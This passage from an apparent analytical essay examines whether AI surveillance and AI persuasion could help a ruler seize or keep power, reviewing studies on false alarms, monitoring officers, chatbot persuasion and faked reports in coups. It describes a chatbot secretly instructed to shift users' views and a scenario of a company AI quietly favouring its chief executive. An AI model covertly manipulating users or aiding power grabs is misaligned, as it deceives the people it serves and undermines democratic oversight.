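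That scenario is hypothetical, and it includes only punishments that can be imposed without sending an officer. A ruler who could confine people by cancelling their tickets would need fewer police, at least to control people who want to keep their jobs and travel normally, but someone willing to walk to a protest would be harder to control.

Weber admits that the system still can't act physically. He quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that China suppresses dissent mainly through millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid, and only secondarily through cameras. Xu's claim that modern dictatorships seldom use watchers on this scale is hard to accept for China, given Pei's account and the Xinjiang figures. Weber agrees with Pei that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door. When Weber wrote, Chinese police robots weren't allowed to arrest anyone, an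 arrangement the police described as "digital assistants, not digital deciders".

He expects robots to start arresting dissidents, and one day they may, but his own examples show why a ruler shouldn't count on it yet. In the autumn of 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng to eat breakfast dumplings. The authorities had weeks of drone and camera footage but didn't foresee how big the rides would get, and they hurriedly banned the rides after bicycles had blocked the highway. Good footage wouldn't have cleared the road if the students had been there to demand a new government.

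### What a system learns from frightened people

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that better technology will solve the problem. Any system that predicts who is dangerous has to set a threshold, and one low enough to avoid missing real opponents will also flag many harmless people and make them angry.

They give an example in which a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and judges each person correctly 99% of the time. It will catch nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. If checking each flag takes one officer a day, a single scan would keep 43 officers busy for a working year of 230 days, which any police force could manage. A weekly scan that flagged different people each time would need more than 2,200 officers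 for every million inhabitants, which is about as many per person as China has in its entire police force.

Accuracy of 99.99% would cut the false alarms to about 100. Adding a second check, 99% accurate like the first, would do the same if the two checks' errors were independent. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

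Their better argument is that the data is unreliable. People who know that the state is watching use code words, leave their phones at home and praise policies they hate. Local officials hide unrest when Beijing wants calm and exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance, and the companies that sell the systems overstate how well they work. A second check that learned from the same data would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned the covid health codes of bank customers red to stop them from travelling to a protest, which would have misled anyone who later used those codes as health data.

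The main example in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* is the end of China's zero-covid policy. For almost three years, local officials used the health codes to help enforce lockdowns. In November 2022, people in many cities protested, some holding up blank sheets of paper that gave censors no words to search for. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions, but police kept detaining some of the protesters.

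The lockdown protests are a good example of surveillance failing to prevent a protest, but a weaker example of distorted signals. The health codes tracked infection and contacts, not dissent. It also isn't clear that the leaders misread the public, since they may have known how unpopular the lockdowns were and persisted anyway. And the government survived the protests without a massacre or any visible defection by its police. It made concessions on covid policy and punished some of the protesters later, when they were no longer gathered together. Surveillance probably helped it do this because, as Anastasopoulos and Lian accept, finding a known person is much easier than predicting who will protest.

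Iran's government had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by having its forces fire live ammunition and by bringing in foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Once surveillance had failed to prevent the protests, the government's survival depended on whether armed people would shoot. If it had dismissed half of its enforcers because the cameras seemed to be working, it might have fallen within the month.

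### Watching the enforcers

Hardly anyone has studied whether surveillance makes soldiers and police less likely to refuse orders, although this may matter more to a coup leader than any effect cameras have on the public. There are a few hints. Several sources told Zenz that superiors in Xinjiang threatened minority police officers with re-education camps if they tried to resign. One assistant policeman described such a threat on a legal advice website. Camera feeds also let Beijing see events on the street without relying on local officials, who might play down a riot. Weber thinks the leadership values this because local officials have careers to protect. He adds that information from Tibet still has to pass through several layers of bureaucrats.

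Live tracking would have made what the South Korean officers did in December 2024 much riskier. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun could keep his men on the far side of a bridge partly because a stalling unit looks much like one stuck in traffic. A president with a live map of every soldier's phone could have told the difference within minutes and bypassed the colonel by calling his deputy.

But the president would still have needed somebody to punish the colonel. Suppose an officer thinks that being punished for stalling is five times as bad as carrying out an order he considers a crime. He will stall if his chance of punishment is below 20%. Suppose the ruler has enough loyal men to arrest 50 officers that night. If 20 officers stall and the ruler can identify only one in ten of them, each faces a 10% risk and keeps stalling. Perfect surveillance raises the risk to 100%, and they give in. But if 500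 officers stall, the ruler can still arrest only 50 of them even with perfect surveillance, so each again faces a 10% risk and keeps stalling.

With these invented numbers, watching the enforcers works well against a few doubters but badly against many. This resembles Singh's coordination game, and it means a ruler should worry about who else can see the map. If the officers in the command centre notice that half the army has stopped moving, they learn that refusal is common, which the ruler wants to hide from them.

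East Germany comes closest to a real test. The Stasi had a department for watching the army and the border troops, and it had informants throughout the police. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen whom the government had assembled let them pass. The local commanders could see how big the crowd was and had no clear order from Berlin to attack, and decades of files on their men's loyalty didn't help anyone decide what to do with the men that evening.

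### After a seizure of power

A leader who seizes power first would find surveillance most useful during consolidation, before machines can replace the enforcers, and may not have to build much of it. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, among them American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and the Xinjiang platform. They expected the features that help authoritarian rule to differ a lot between democracies and autocracies, but found such features in both, including centralised data and human checks that users ignored in practice. Six cases, chosen partly because they were well documented, can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a usurper in a democracy could inherit working tools, along with the staff who run them and who might object to their new purpose.

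Building a surveillance system from nothing would take much longer. China proposed the Golden Shield in 1998 and finished its first stage in 2005. A new government that fears a countercoup next month can't wait that long.

With the tools in place, a state could need few people to make arrests. A country of 50 million would need nearly 900,000 watchers to have as many per head as East Germany. Suppose software did all the watching, and the government wanted to arrest 5,000 opponents a year, or about 14 a day. If each arrest took six officers a whole shift, 84 officers would have to be on duty, and a force of perhaps 150 would allow for days off. Guards, drivers and judges might bring the total to a few thousand. A ruler could choose that many people for their loyalty, as Yoon tried to do with his generals.

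The estimate depends on the assumption that people are arrested one at a time and don't resist. Six officers aren't enough if a neighbourhood surrounds their van, and if a whole city resists, the ruler needs an army again. Xinjiang's government was evidently unwilling to risk that, since it put police stations every few hundred metres in its cities.

Depending on so few officers also gives each of them more power. Twenty refusals among 200,000 police would go unnoticed, but twenty among 150 would prevent several arrests every day, and the people on the list would soon hear about it. The officers would know this and might ask for a great deal in return for staying loyal.

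## Whether AI persuasion can win the cooperation that force would compel

A ruler who depends on a few officers could try to persuade them instead of paying or threatening them. In experiments, AI is already better than humans at changing minds, so perhaps it could win over some people the ruler would otherwise have to coerce.

How useful AI persuasion is to a ruler depends on whose cooperation the ruler needs. Voters might give a leader power legally. After a seizure, the ruler needs the public to tolerate the new government. The ruler also needs officers and officials to carry out orders, or to stand aside while others do. Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from ordinary adults who volunteered to type to a chatbot for a few minutes, so it is mostly relevant to voters.

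### How far a conversation moves opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points. About two fifths of an earlier version's effect remained after a month.

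People hold on to their candidates more firmly. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political adverts, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten participants there changed their answer when asked how they would vote that day.

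In the American experiment, far fewer people changed their vote. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, people were about 2 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than before. The pro-Trump chatbot gained him about 1.4 points. Lin and colleagues estimate that slightly more than a third of the change in candidate preference lasted for over a month, based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later one. But when they compared the two groups directly at the follow-up, the difference in candidate preference was no longer statistically significant. The comparison may have missed a real difference, because the remaining effect was small and some participants hadn't come back.

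#### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with unusually skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues they expected to argue best and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

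| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they put more facts in their messages, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

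The AI's lead over human persuaders had mostly disappeared when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

#### Why the models persuade

AI seems to win mainly by giving people more information than a human can type. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

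The 2025 experiments had supported the same conclusion. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point, and training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Open models gained more when a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the most promising of at least a dozen draft replies. This made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as GPT-4o had been in August 2024. Neither a would-be ruler nor the ruler's opponents would therefore need exclusive access to the best AI to persuade people.

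The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model using every method they tested would move opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. But 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average model in the study. Lying doesn't seem to make the models persuasive, since a model told to invent facts did no better than one told to use real ones. Lying also does the persuader little harm, since in the 2026 study, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

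### Persuasion outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, people were paid to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. The researchers built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

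The hidden persuasion had hardly any effect. Eight weeks of it shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance. A single open argument about the policy, given to another group at the end, shifted support by 21 points.

Most conversations gave the chatbot no opening to mention basic income, and it did so in only 3.4% of them. Of the people it was meant to persuade, 40% never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen one connected with jobs and money and later added economic news to the home page. A passing remark also persuades less than a sustained argument. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings got more than twice as many of these remarks but were no more persuaded than the rest.

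Users were also a little more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but it would be easier to catch.

The study by Velez and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to testing Kastner's scenario, in which a company's AI quietly favours its chief executive, and it makes that part of his story harder to believe. It doesn't refute the scenario, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, told it to be discreet, and tested one issue over two months, while Kastner's AI has years to work on a few important people whose wishes it knows.

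### Voters

A shift of a few points is enough to win a close election. Yoon's narrow win in 2022 gave him command of the army he later sent to the National Assembly. If one voter in 200 switches from one candidate to the other, the gap between them changes by one point. If a conversation with an AI makes 2% of people switch, a campaign would have to reach a quarter of all voters shortly before the election to change the gap by that much. If it reached them a month earlier and only a third of the effect lasted, it would have to reach three quarters.

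Reaching a quarter of an electorate with a six-minute argument is hard. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, during a midterm campaign, concerned elections or voting. People who do raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to have the firmest opinions. Campaigns can send text messages instead, but these are easy to ignore.

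The other side can use AI too. In the American experiment, the chatbots for both candidates were persuasive, so two campaigns with similar tools and reach might largely cancel each other out. A company that decides which arguments its widely used model will make might be an exception. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such suppliers could gain power even if everybody had equal access to their products.

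Voters' distrust of machines is an unreliable defence against AI persuasion. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still persuaded some of them. Research so far hasn't found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Suspicion of political bias may be a better defence, since Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models were less persuasive when people perceived them as biased.

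Political adverts typically shift vote choices by less than a percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), yet campaigns still spend heavily on them. AI could persuade voters more effectively than adverts do and decide an occasional election. The winner would hold a lawful office, which would give them a head start whether they seized power before or after automating force, but they would still need someone to physically keep legislators out of the legislature.

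### The public after a seizure

Once a leader has seized power, what people do matters more than what they think, and their actions can differ from their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to get British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, talking with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

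The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition. A model told to give many facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

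A new ruler could therefore probably use AI more easily to bring supporters to a rally than to make opponents content. Some supporters might volunteer as auxiliary police. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries hardly any risk, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would join a militia.

The ruler's bigger problem is the minority who would resist. Suppose that in a city of ten million, 3% of people are ready to protest. If AI persuades one in five of them to stay at home, 240,000 still come, more than three times the number of protesters the police let pass in Leipzig in 1989. Even a large shift in average opinion towards the ruler might not reduce turnout much, because the people most willing to take risks are probably among the hardest to persuade.

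Persuasion might still help the ruler by keeping moderates from joining the protesters, as Xu suggests they otherwise might. If AI reconciled enough moderates to the new government, the remaining protesters would be fewer and easier to arrest, and the ruler would need fewer enforcers.

A dictator would also have some advantages that Velez and colleagues' chatbot lacked. A government that has closed the opposition's newspapers can close the opposition's chatbots too, and users annoyed by a biased assistant can't switch to a better one if they are all biased. The government could even make people sit through an argument, for example when they apply for a benefit or a passport. But people might then learn to type whatever ends the conversation soonest. The ruler would collect millions of approving answers that reveal very little, just as surveillance reveals little when people are too frightened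 to show what they think.

Chatbots also cannot relieve a food shortage by persuading people. These experiments were about policies and candidates that most participants could discuss calmly, and none tested persuasion on people who had just lost their right to vote.

### Officers and officials

Apparently no one has published an experiment on whether AI can persuade soldiers to obey an unlawful order. Such an experiment would be hard to run ethically, and few armies would want to publish the result. The closest evidence comes from two studies of cadets, which suggest different answers.

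In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American cadets spent three months doing command exercises with an adviser, either a talking robot or a person. They then decided how many soldiers' lives to risk to spare civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, and the robot was as influential as the human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Since every cadet got advice, we can't tell how many would have changed their answer just because they were asked twice.

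In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets and trainee officers in Australia short films through the sights of a simulated gun. They had to decide whether to shoot a stranger who might be holding a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some films carried labels like those of an AI system that recognises objects, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the participants' decisions, apparently because they trusted their own eyes.

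Advice may count for more when an officer can't easily check it. Anyone can see whether a man is holding a camera, but a colonel who receives a decree at midnight may not know whether it is constitutional. If the South Korean army corps whose legal director objected to martial law had relied on an AI adviser that approved the decree, its commander might have lost a good reason to hold back. But the American cadets switched back as soon as they heard the opposite advice, so a plotter might have to control every adviser, human or AI, whom an officer could call.

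The numbers needed also differ from those in an election. Suppose a plan needs ten particular colonels, and each has an independent 20% chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is about one in ten million. Now suppose, generously, that AI persuasion adds 12 points to each colonel's chance of agreeing, about as much as it shifts opinions about policy. The chance that all ten agree rises only to about one in 90,000. If each colonel starts at 85%, though, the same 12 points raise it from 20% to 74%. Persuasion of this strength could therefore complete a conspiracy among people who are nearly willing, but not create one among people who are mostly opposed, as American soldiers seem to be, judging by surveys.

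A leader can usually do better by choosing people than by persuading them. Yoon put school friends in key posts, which took no persuasion. Trying to persuade an officer also reveals what the leader wants, and a written conversation gives the officer evidence to show a prosecutor. The AI would also be a stranger to the officer, while his commander may have known him for twenty years. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their AI outperformed only people who were strangers to the listener, and that it might do less well against someone the listener already trusts.

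### Changing what people expect

In the coordination game, plotters can recruit an officer who dislikes the coup by changing what he expects other officers to do, and a false report may be enough.

The game's two colonels show how much easier this can be than argument. Colonel B, who prefers the government, joins only if he thinks Colonel A is more than 67% likely to join. Suppose he puts the likelihood at 50%. To win him over by argument alone, the plotters would have to make a successful coup twice as attractive to him, which would make it as attractive as the government's survival. An argument that made it 12% more attractive would lower his threshold only from 67% to 64%, and he still wouldn't join. But a convincing report that A's regiment was already on the move could raise his estimate from 50% to 70%, and he would then join even though his politics hadn't changed.

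Persuasion experiments provide very little evidence about whether AI could convince officers that a power grab will succeed, because they measure people's own views and actions, not their beliefs about who will win a fight. AI's persuasive effects fade over months, but that is also irrelevant because officers need to believe a false report only until enough of them have acted on it, which could take a few hours.

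Plotters lied to officers long before AI, as in the commanders' meeting that Davidson described. AI makes some lies easier to produce, such as a fake video of a general declaring his support, or thousands of fake citizens celebrating online. It could also answer worried officers individually, at any hour, with a consistent story. Similar lies could discourage public resistance, because someone who would march with a hundred thousand others may stay at home if everyone online seems to have accepted the new government.

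But an officer can often check a claim about who is winning, as the plotters of July 1944 found, and his life may depend on doing so. In Seoul, 190 lawmakers took part in the vote to end martial law, and any of them could have used a phone to contradict a fake report that the vote had failed. Armies can also agree in advance on how a real order will arrive and whom to call about a doubtful one.

Fakes can do damage even when nobody believes them, because they give people a reason to doubt what is real. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and spent months abroad. He looked so stiff in his New Year video that some opponents called it a deepfake, though nobody has shown that it was one. A week later a few soldiers seized the national radio station, said the speech had increased their doubts about his fitness to govern, and called for an uprising. Loyal forces defeated them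 within hours.

If officers stop trusting broadcasts altogether, most of them will probably stay in barracks until they know more. That would hurt a leader who needs them to make arrests that night, but help one whose machines already control the capital.
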